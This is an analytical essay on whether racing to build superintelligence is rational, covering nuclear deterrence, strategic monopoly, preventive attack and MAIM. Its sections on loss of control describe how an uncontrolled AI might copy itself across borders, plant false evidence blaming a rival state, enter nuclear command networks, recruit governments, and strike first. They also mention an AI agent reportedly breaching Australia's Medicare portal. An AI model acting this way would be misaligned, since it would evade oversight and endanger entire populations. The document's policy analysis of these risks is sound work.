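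Deterrence could weaken without disappearing. Suppose AI allowed the United States to destroy 90% of Russia's weapons. Most academic theorists would consider this nearly worthless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American policymakers have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who agreed might make bolder threats, and Moscow would have to take them more seriously. *Against racing to AGI* adds that even a false impression that a rival could find a state's weapons might undermine deterrence.

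### Fearon's objection

Fearon thinks states could defeat all these methods with countermeasures, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. Some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no machine can know the route in advance. A first strike also involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together, so even an excellent planner couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. A president who ordered one would have to rely on an untested estimate and risk losing several cities if it was wrong.

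Fearon draws here on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that some of the necessary calculations may be impossible for any computer. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that would make deception more effective and preserve deterrence.

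Fearon complains that people can't discuss policy sensibly if they assume a superintelligence can do anything that physics allows. On that assumption, he says, racing wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. He makes an exception for an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear arsenal, and isn't sure what anyone could do about it. This exception may be broader than it sounds, since a superintelligence might get similar results through bribery or forged orders. But it would have to succeed with a great many officers before any of them reported it.

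Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real danger. They suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against relying on any list of countermeasures, but it gives no positive reason to expect a superintelligence would succeed.

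Pimpale offers a more concrete reply, though he doesn't address Fearon by name. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors has to spend ten times as much as the side building missiles. AI could reverse this by doing most of the design and engineering for the state that leads in AI, lowering its costs while its rival's stayed the same. He thinks military hardware could cost a tenth as much to develop and make by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

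Pimpale's evidence supports a large saving better than a tenfold one. At two launch companies he examines, research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would still be 31–51% of the total, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make production and parts much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, citing a satellite instrument that can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Even a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. These numbers are illustrative, but the state with the missiles can also add cheap decoys, so the leader would need a very large cost advantage.

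### Slow factories and stolen models

A superintelligence could design a weapon quickly, but a country would still have to build it and train its army to use it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Fearon thinks the largest military gains might go to whichever country learns to run its defence industry far better, which he believes depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

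These delays would slow both the builder and its rivals. A country that discovered in 2035 that its submarines were visible couldn't replace them by 2036. Winter-Levy therefore thinks the important question is whether one state can turn AI into a military advantage faster than the others can adapt. Rivals would notice if the builder filled the oceans with sensors or launched thousands of interceptors, and they could respond before the work was finished. They might not notice if the builder used a new AI to get more out of intelligence data it already had, so it could learn to track mobile launchers, for instance, without giving any warning.

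Speed also distinguishes superintelligence from an ordinary new weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a way to accelerate all future military innovation, which might let the builder defeat each countermeasure before its rival had finished installing it. Katzke and Futerman point out that slower progress would let rivals keep up or interfere. The strong version of step 3 is plausible if AI improves very quickly and industry can keep pace. If either is slow, Fearon's countermeasures seem good enough.

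Spies might also prevent a lead from lasting. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's volume that the leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. A country that stole a perfect copy of the system but had only a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers and weapons designers. If the owner's copies also kept improving the system, that country would have to keep stealing new versions.

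### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, but it never used one against the Soviet Union or forced it to abandon its nuclear programme. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous parts of atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. During the monopoly, communist governments took power across much of Eastern Europe. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning but relied on an airlift to supply the city.

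Winter-Levy takes this as evidence that states don't always use all the power they have. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. He adds that overwhelming technology didn't bring victory in Vietnam or over the Taliban.

But the United States held back partly because its position was weak. It had only a few dozen bombs as late as mid-1948, its bombers would have had to fight their way to their targets, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in reply. Its monopoly on one weapon fell far short of a strategic monopoly. A superintelligence that could quickly supply many kinds of weapon might remove all three obstacles. With help from spies, the Soviet Union also caught up by building a device that the Americans already had. But if research ran at ten times its former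 speed, four years would bring 40 years of progress, and a rival would be chasing a leader that was still accelerating.

In another respect, the comparison with the American nuclear monopoly makes dominance look too easy. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but China and Russia have them today, so a state that built superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

The Soviet reaction is at least as relevant to step 3 as the American restraint. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, without waiting to see whether the United States, his wartime ally, would use its advantage with restraint.

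### Whether dominance by a benign power is a threat

A state can depend on another's will without being in much danger. Canada couldn't have resisted a determined American invasion at any time in the past century, but it has seen no need to sabotage American weapons laboratories. Step 3 could likewise be true of a superintelligence without putting other states in much danger, if its owner were friendly and certain to remain so.

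Other states would struggle to ensure that the owner remained friendly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney observes that few promises a government makes before it becomes dominant could bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. As a possible exception, he suggests that the builder could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI that lacked the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a firm constraint. Other states would also need a way to check that the AI had this rule, and the builder would have to give up some control over the system to make the promise credible.

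Delaney also distinguishes between an advantage that lets a state win any conflict and one that lets it win while losing almost nothing. In the first case, conquering China might still not be worthwhile for the United States, because it would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth and perhaps risk losing a few cities. A rival would be in more danger in the second case, because only conscience and domestic politics would restrain the stronger state.

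### The case for a lead by democracies

Some writers accept that a state controlling superintelligence would dominate the others, and conclude that it should be a democracy. Rendall and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner wanted a large American lead and feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship last indefinitely, a fear they consider reasonable. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand.

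Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace is compatible with this, since a coalition in the lead could offer to slow down if others did too. A rival would still wonder whether the pause was meant to keep it permanently behind.

The case for a democratic lead is good if somebody is certain to build a superintelligence soon and its owner is certain to dominate. Voters, courts and newspapers restrain democratic governments at home, though a superintelligence project might weaken them. They restrain what those governments do abroad less reliably, as the American role in overthrowing the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 showed. It also may not be certain that somebody will build a superintelligence soon, because China may not be racing to do so, though Rendall and colleagues warn that it may start if Americans keep saying it already is.

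A *Lawfare* article argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and that if deterrence doesn't survive, states will take great risks to preserve it, whoever wins. Supporters of a lead could answer the second point by saying that a democracy would use the resulting power better. That may be true, but everyone would first have to live through a dangerous period in which the democracy's rivals tried to save their deterrents.

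Katzke and Futerman think the language of Amodei and Aschenbrenner gives Beijing and Moscow good reason to feel threatened. For Moscow, 1991 is the year the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and China's rulers would presumably notice that a ruling Communist Party lost its country that year. Katzke and Futerman add that Chinese strategists stress a form of stability that depends on both sides remaining vulnerable, which a strategic monopoly would end. They infer the threat from American writing and Chinese doctrine, which are weaker evidence than a direct statement from either government. Delaney estimates a 70% or so chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. One reason for doubt is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

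A non-aligned country such as Indonesia or Brazil has no nuclear deterrent to lose, and neither superpower is trying to overthrow its government. So it might welcome cheap medicines and faster growth from whichever nation controlled the superintelligence. But it has some freedom now because the great powers compete for its support, and a single dominant power wouldn't need to compete.

### What determines *r*

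On the scale introduced earlier, *r* measures these differences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in effect sets *r* close to 0 for whoever comes second, because it assumes the winner dominates completely. But *r* depends on how likely the owner is to coerce a particular state, how well that state would do if left alone, and how badly it would do if coerced. Delaney counts the removal of the Chinese Communist Party as disempowerment even if China prospers. Many Chinese citizens might rate that outcome higher than the party would, but the party would decide how to respond.

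With invented values for three kinds of state, the calculation looks like this:

| State | Chance the owner leaves it alone | Value if left alone | Value if coerced | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally | 95% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Non-aligned state | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Nuclear-armed adversary without a working deterrent | 40% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

If the builder has a 90% chance of keeping control and every state rates its present situation at 0.5, the project is worth 0.78 to the ally, 0.47 to the non-aligned state and 0.21 to the adversary. The ally wants the builder to finish, the non-aligned state is nearly indifferent, and the adversary has a strong reason to stop the project.

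If Fearon is right and the adversary's deterrent survives, the builder has less to gain from coercing the adversary and can do it less harm. If the adversary's chance of being left alone rises to 80% and its value if coerced rises to 0.3, *r* doubles to 0.46. The project is then worth about 0.41 to the adversary. It would still prefer the present, but it would lose 0.09 instead of 0.29. That loss might justify more spying and a larger arsenal, but it would hardly justify risking a nuclear war.

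## Why loss of control would endanger every state

Nuclear weapons might protect a state from a rival that has built a superintelligence and controls it, but they would be much less useful against a superintelligence that nobody controls. Threats of retaliation work on governments because governments have cities they don't want to lose. A runaway system would have no cities, though it would need data centres and power stations. A state could threaten to bomb those, but many of them might stand in countries that had done nothing wrong. In a reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

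Step 4 of the argument holds only if loss of control endangers both the builder, which knows the system best, and distant countries that had no part in the project.

### The symmetry argument

Katzke and Futerman start from the belief among supporters of racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, the system would have to be able to defeat today's armed forces, every other advanced AI of its time, and any plausible coalition of armies and AIs. It could then defeat its builder's army too. So if the builder loses control, the builder's survival depends on what the system does, just as everyone else's does.

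This reasoning, which concerns only what the system could do, shows that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring dominance should also regard losing control of it as a mortal danger to their own country. It doesn't show that the system would attack anyone. To establish that, step 4 needs the further premise that an uncontrolled system would have goals that people might obstruct, or that require something people need. There are fairly good reasons to expect this, since most large goals are easier to achieve with more resources, but a system could be strong enough to defeat every army on Earth and have no goal that would lead it to do so.

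The symmetry argument also assumes that the power belongs to the system itself. Suppose the United States gained its advantage because a superintelligence designed interceptors, American factories built them and American officers decided when to fire them. If the system stopped obeying, it would lose the factories and the officers. It could still design superb weapons, which is alarming but much less than a strategic monopoly. Katzke and Futerman answer that nuclear weapons need people to use them, whereas much of a superintelligence's military value would come from acting on its own. That seems right for a state in a hurry, because the more it automates its factories and weapons to gain an advantage quickly, the more of that advantage it loses to the system when control fails.

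The system would start out inside the builder's networks, perhaps running its laboratories and advising its generals. The builder would therefore have a little less time to prepare than a country that had kept the system at a distance.

If Fearon is right that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, the symmetry argument is much weaker, because a system that can't disarm Russia for the Pentagon presumably can't do so for itself. States would then also gain less from racing. But a system could do terrible damage without being able to win a war against a nuclear power, so step 4 doesn't depend entirely on the symmetry argument.

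### Why borders would not contain the harm

Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do now. Each government could remove copies only from computers on its own territory. Suppose copies have reached 30 countries, and each country has an independent 95% chance of finding and deleting every copy on its territory. The chance that all 30 succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and a single failure might be enough for the system to return.

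The odds improve if the system can run only on thousands of advanced chips, because few countries have data centres that large. With five countries, the chance of success is about 77%. Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop one on widely available hardware, which would increase the number of countries that might harbour a copy.

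A system that sought more resources would have no particular reason to stop at the border of the country where it was built. States respect one another's borders, when they do, largely because crossing them is dangerous. A system that could overpower any army would face little danger, and the resources it might seek are scattered around the world. A large share of the most advanced chips, for instance, comes from Taiwan.

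Some kinds of harm spread whether or not anyone intends them to. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises run by RAND, the American research organisation, in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a global pandemic. The 119 participants were officials, analysts and specialists. The designers wrote the pandemic into the scenario, so it isn't a finding, but covid showed that a virus can cross borders. Software flaws spread harm in a similar way. Hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries use the same programs, so a flaw that lets an AI system into one of them may let it into the rest.

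An uncontrolled system could also look for human allies. Lukas Gloor suggests that it might offer to help a weak government dominate the world, which is more plausible if that government expects to be destroyed anyway. Suppose the government values its current prospects at 0.1 on the scale used earlier. It thinks the system has a 30% chance of keeping its promise, which would be worth 0.9, and expects 0 otherwise. Accepting is then worth 0.27, so the government prefers to accept, though this increases the danger for every other government. Rendall and colleagues add that the system could gain leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing secrets, so some governments might help it for fear of what it would do if they refused.

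Governments would therefore have to respond together and quickly, which they aren't good at. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The exercises showed a need for international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Officials also had to consider whether to share what they knew only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

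In the exercise, the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. A builder that had lost control of a superintelligence would have a much worse failure to admit. It might spend the first few days hoping to fix the problem quietly, when other countries could most need to know about it.

### Mistaking the system for a rival

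A country under attack has to work out who is attacking before it can respond sensibly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to explore this problem. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

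In the first half, a huge cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide. Reports described similar attacks elsewhere in the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were seizing factories, and nobody knew their goals.

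The players' preferred responses differed widely depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A runaway AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading |

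Players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. If a runaway AI were responsible, a mistake would alienate the country whose help the United States most needed, and perhaps start a war with it.

Four exercises are too few to show how often governments would make this mistake. The organisers also revealed the true culprit after a week, whereas a real AI system might keep its role hidden. A capable system could leave false evidence pointing to Beijing, or attack both countries and let each blame the other. All the players represented Washington, but Chinese leaders would face the same question about the United States, and they might reasonably treat an attack by an American AI as an American attack.

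Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in three days before OpenAI issued a security alert about its agents. A company can survive three days of uncertainty, but that would be a very long time for a nuclear power whose warning systems had just stopped working.

The nuclear case is the most frightening. Rendall and colleagues warn that states losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, with the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent. They also point out that a covert cyberattack could compromise a government's forces without its knowledge. An uncontrolled system might enter a nuclear command network only to look for computing power or information. The country that found it there couldn't easily distinguish this from preparation for a first strike, and its response might kill millions of people whom the system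 was not trying to harm.

States could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, because a government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could claim that its AI had escaped. Once other states knew that this excuse was available, they might not believe a government that really had lost control. RAND's players wanted a private channel to Beijing for talking about runaway AI, set up before any crisis. They also listed measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and making plans to disable dangerous robots.

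### How much of humanity would survive

Few researchers have tested in detail the claim that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is one attempt. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. All three were sceptical, and they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI that tried to kill us could succeed using nuclear weapons, germs or changes to the climate, and left aside whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

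| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | Somebody would have to make them without international monitors noticing |

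The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that exploding all of them would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and would leave some farmland free of radiation. The team found germs more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make every year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

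The team also found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating once the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident and all would be immensely difficult to carry out, though he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

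The study suggests that extinction would be much harder to cause than many discussions of AI imply, but it is far less reassuring about the survival of states. The 800,000 survivors of that disease would average about 4,000 per country, too few to keep a power station running, let alone an army. The team thought nuclear war would probably fall short of extinction, but even a war that spared most of Africa and South America could end the United States, Russia and China as states, and it would be one of the quickest ways to destroy their governments.

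An AI would also need much less to end a state than to end the human species. Without aiming to kill anyone, it could take over the government's decisions and leave people to maintain its power stations. It would still need control of important physical systems and probably some human help. Such permanent subjection, which Vermeer's team didn't study, would be as final for a government as extinction.

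Vermeer's requirement that the AI aim at extinction is also open to question, because a superintelligence could do harm as a by-product of other goals. For example, it might run a vast chemical industry that released dangerous gases. The study's three routes all use known dangers as weapons, which is a sensible place to start, but they don't cover everything an indifferent system might do to the planet.

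### Which states have the most to lose

States don't all lose the same amount when control becomes less likely, even though all of them are in danger. On the scale used earlier, a project is worth *p* × *r* to another state, where *p* is the builder's chance of keeping control. Suppose *r* is 0.9 for a close ally and 0.1 for an adversary, and new evidence cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.4.

| State | Value when *p* is 0.8 | Value when *p* is 0.4 | Loss |
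|---|---|---|---|
| Ally (*r* = 0.9) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Adversary (*r* = 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both values halve, but the ally loses nine times as much as the adversary, because the ally expected to share the benefits of a controlled system and the adversary expected little from one.

If both states value their present situation at 0.5, the ally also changes sides. It supports the project when *p* is 0.8 and opposes it when *p* is 0.4, and its position changes at 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The adversary opposes the project at any value of *p*, because even perfect control would give it only 0.1. So a disagreement among the builder's engineers about whether their safeguards work ought to matter a great deal to Britain or Australia, but it might change very little for China.

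This calculation scores loss of control as 0 for everyone, and the adversary's attitude could be stranger if that is wrong. Say that some losses of control are recoverable, so that on average the outcome is worth 0.2 to every state. The project's value to the adversary is then

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12

when *p* is 0.8, and

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16

when *p* is 0.4. The adversary now does slightly better when the builder is more likely to lose control, because it would rather take its chances with a runaway machine than live under its enemy. It still prefers the present to either. But it has no reason to help the builder with its safeguards, and might be tempted to interfere with them.

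How many governments think like this depends on whether they consider defeat as bad as annihilation. Katzke and Futerman note that on a strict realist view, in which states care about their own survival above all, being at an enemy's total mercy is already the worst case, so human extinction is no worse. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, the physicist who set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Most citizens would probably agree with Compton. It is less clear that most rulers would, since they have more to lose from conquest than their citizens do.

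Australia has already suffered a minor case of this kind of harm, despite being a close American ally. In 2026, an agent from OpenAI, an American company, reportedly breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

A breach of one portal is far less serious than a threat to Australia's survival. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The Medicare case is relevant to only one of these abilities, getting into real-world systems. It supports the least controversial part of step 4, the claim that harm can cross borders without a hostile government behind it.

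### Why the danger might not be universal

Some losses of control would be local, or at least recoverable. A system that escaped early, while still clumsy, might wreck a few companies before people deleted it. Countries would also suffer unequally. North Korea, with few computers connected to the outside world, would have less to fear from an attack on shared networks than Estonia, whose government runs largely online. But these points mostly apply to systems short of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that people's only chance of stopping a misaligned system would come before it reached that level. If they are right, the recoverable cases aren't really counterexamples to step 4, though they are a good reason not to treat every rogue agent as a global catastrophe.

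Cappelen and colleagues examine an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They classify the "survival stories" in which one of the premises is false. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might decide not to let it. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to spare us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

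Step 4 applies only after most of these stories have failed. By then, neither technical barriers nor human restraint has prevented somebody from building a superintelligence, and oversight has failed, since nobody can direct, correct or stop it. Unless people regain control, they have to hope that its goals lead it to leave them alone.

This explains how someone can be fairly optimistic about AI and still accept step 4. Suppose each of the four stories has a 50% chance of saving us if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But once three have failed, the chance of disaster is 50%. Cappelen and colleagues use their classification to roughly estimate the overall danger, but a government watching a rival's runaway superintelligence would need to know the chance of disaster once the other three stories have failed.

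Their argument also covers the next few thousand years, as Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper. Over that time even a small yearly risk becomes serious. Cappelen and colleagues say in their reply that nation states might also cause extinction-level catastrophes. A cabinet deciding whether to sabotage a rival's data centre has a much shorter horizon, and the possibility that a system will turn on humanity at some point in the next two thousand years is a poor reason to do it now.

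An uncontrolled system might be indifferent to people, which would offer them little protection, as Hawking's flooded anthill shows. The effects of its indifference would depend on how many resources its goals required. A system that needed one large data centre to work on mathematics forever could leave the rest of the Earth alone, but one that sought as much computing power as possible could not. A system's intelligence doesn't determine which kind it would be. A builder looking for military advantage would presumably train its system to pursue ambitious goals, which makes the first kind less likely.

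A system with ambitious goals might still prefer peace, because wars destroy things that both sides want. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) explains why countries sometimes fight anyway, and its theory extends naturally to machines. Suppose people and an uncontrolled system must divide resources worth 1 in total. The system would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the system and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to people. Any agreement that gives the system between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than fighting.

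But the system may be getting stronger. If in a year it would win with probability 0.95, war would then be worth 0.85 to it, and people couldn't expect to keep more than 0.15. Both sides would gain today if the system promised never to take more than 0.6, but nobody could enforce that promise later. People who saw this coming might choose to fight now and get 0.3, and a system that expected this would have a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues, citing Simon Goldstein's "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?" among other works, describe the same danger, that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even though both preferred to cooperate. Any nuclear power could start such a war by itself, and every other state would be drawn into it.

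Peace could also leave people with a very small share. If the system were certain to win a war and would lose only 2% of the total by fighting, it would accept no less than 98%, leaving people 2%. They might still live rather well, since 2% of what a superintelligence could produce may be more than everything people have now. The philosopher Morgan Luck has argued that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Many people might agree with him, but their governments would still have lost the power to decide anything important.

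The most practical hope is that other AI systems might defend us. RAND's players thought that protecting the country from AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI, and some wanted a plan to keep developing AI during an attack. If several countries had systems almost as capable as the one that escaped, those systems might find its copies, repair the flaws it exploited and help people contain it.

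Whether other AIs could stop a runaway system depends largely on how quickly AI is advancing. If progress were slow, the defenders would be close behind the system and would probably outnumber it, but if progress were fast, a defender six months behind might be far too weak to stop it. Supporters of racing can't rely much on such defenders, because Katzke and Futerman define a decisive military advantage as one that no coalition of armies and AIs could overcome. If other AIs could stop the system after its builder lost control, they could also have stopped it while it still obeyed, so the builder would never have had the dominance that justified the race.

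The defenders would have to be trustworthy too. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned system might not stay aligned, especially while competing with powerful misaligned ones. A defender that must win by any means is under pressure to drop its restraints, just as a government in a race is. Even a defender that stayed loyal would serve whoever controlled it. The United States and China might each have one to protect their own networks and armed forces, while most other countries would have to ask one of those two countries for help and accept its terms.

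## Why rivals might act before superintelligence is built

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence has its best chance of stopping it before it is built. Until then, the project consists of people, chips and power lines in known places, with no superintelligence to defend them. Strategists would call an attack at this stage preventive, because it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is an attempt to strike first when an enemy is about to attack.

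### Promises that nobody can enforce

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War", which the previous section applied to people and machines, is about states. A state that is about to become much stronger has the same trouble making a promise others can rely on, because no higher authority will hold it to its word later. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance, even if both sides have perfectly accurate information about each other.

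A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by making concessions in advance, such as giving up territory or closing bases. This works when the expected shift in power is small compared with the losses from fighting, which helps explain why ordinary economic growth rarely starts wars. It fails when no concession could make up for how helpless the other state would later be. A strategic monopoly would be about the largest shift in power possible.

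Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its system only for peaceful purposes. Delaney adds that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests, so Beijing has grounds for doubt too.

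Fear of decline doesn't always lead to war. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without going to war. However, Britain could expect to survive an American lead, while a state facing a hostile superintelligence might not survive.

### What the risk of lost control adds

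Fearon's problem concerns how the builder will choose to use its power. Even if that problem were solved and every state fully trusted the builder's promise of restraint, the promise would not help if the system escaped, because the builder would no longer be making the decisions.

The scale from earlier sections can show how much this matters. Let *m* be the value to a rival of its present situation, *s* the chance that an attack stops the project, and *c* the cost of attacking. If the rival waits, it gets *p* × *r*. If it attacks, it gets

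*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × *r* − *c*.

Attacking is better than waiting if

*c* < *s* × (*m* − *p* × *r*).

Suppose *m* is 0.7, *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5. If the builder has an 80% chance of keeping control, the rival should attack if its loss from attacking is below 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.24) = 0.23. If that chance is 40%, the limit rises to 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.12) = 0.29. A rival that doubts the builder's control therefore has more reason to attack. The next table shows the largest loss the rival should accept if it also trusts a promise from the builder.

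| What the rival expects from a builder in control | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable coercion (*r* = 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| To be left as it is now (*r* = 0.7) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| A share of the benefits (*r* = 0.9) | No reason to attack | No reason to attack | 0.17 |

If a rival trusts the builder's promise to leave it alone, it has no motive to stop the project when the builder is certain to keep control, but it keeps most of that motive when the builder will probably lose control. In the second case, even a state that expects to share the benefits has a reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that allies would be justified in being gravely concerned about an automated research loop. An ally is very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Virginia, but it might have other means of stopping the project. The Netherlands, for example, is home to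 ASML, which makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

These figures assume that the project will succeed if nobody stops it, that a successful attack preserves the rival's present situation for good, and that a failed attack changes nothing except what the rival loses by attacking. The assumption about failed attacks is the least realistic, because a builder that had survived one would probably be angrier. If a failed attack lowers *r* from 0.3 to 0.1, the limit at *p* = 0.8 falls from 0.23 to 0.15. The builder might also hurry afterwards and take fewer precautions, which would reduce *p*.

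The example also gives loss of control a value of 0. If control can sometimes be recovered, so that the average outcome of losing it is worth 0.2, the two limits become 0.21 and 0.23, and doubt about control makes little difference. Such doubt has a strong effect only on a government that thinks losing control would be much worse than living under the builder.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this motive. They assume that the major powers will understand the danger and can disrupt one another's AI projects. A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect rivals to sabotage it, and may decide not to try.

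The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. It begins with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on the facilities that run AI. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Each step is meant to give the builder a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that states were already close to deterring one another in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, because intelligence services already spy on foreign AI, and cyber forces already have a mandate to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. To make the arrangement more stable, they recommend that states explain what would provoke them, agree on ways to inspect each other's projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that others see it as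 an escalation.

MAIM is thus both a prediction and a policy, and a person could accept one without the other. Delaney divides the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally | About 70% |
| China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
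| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

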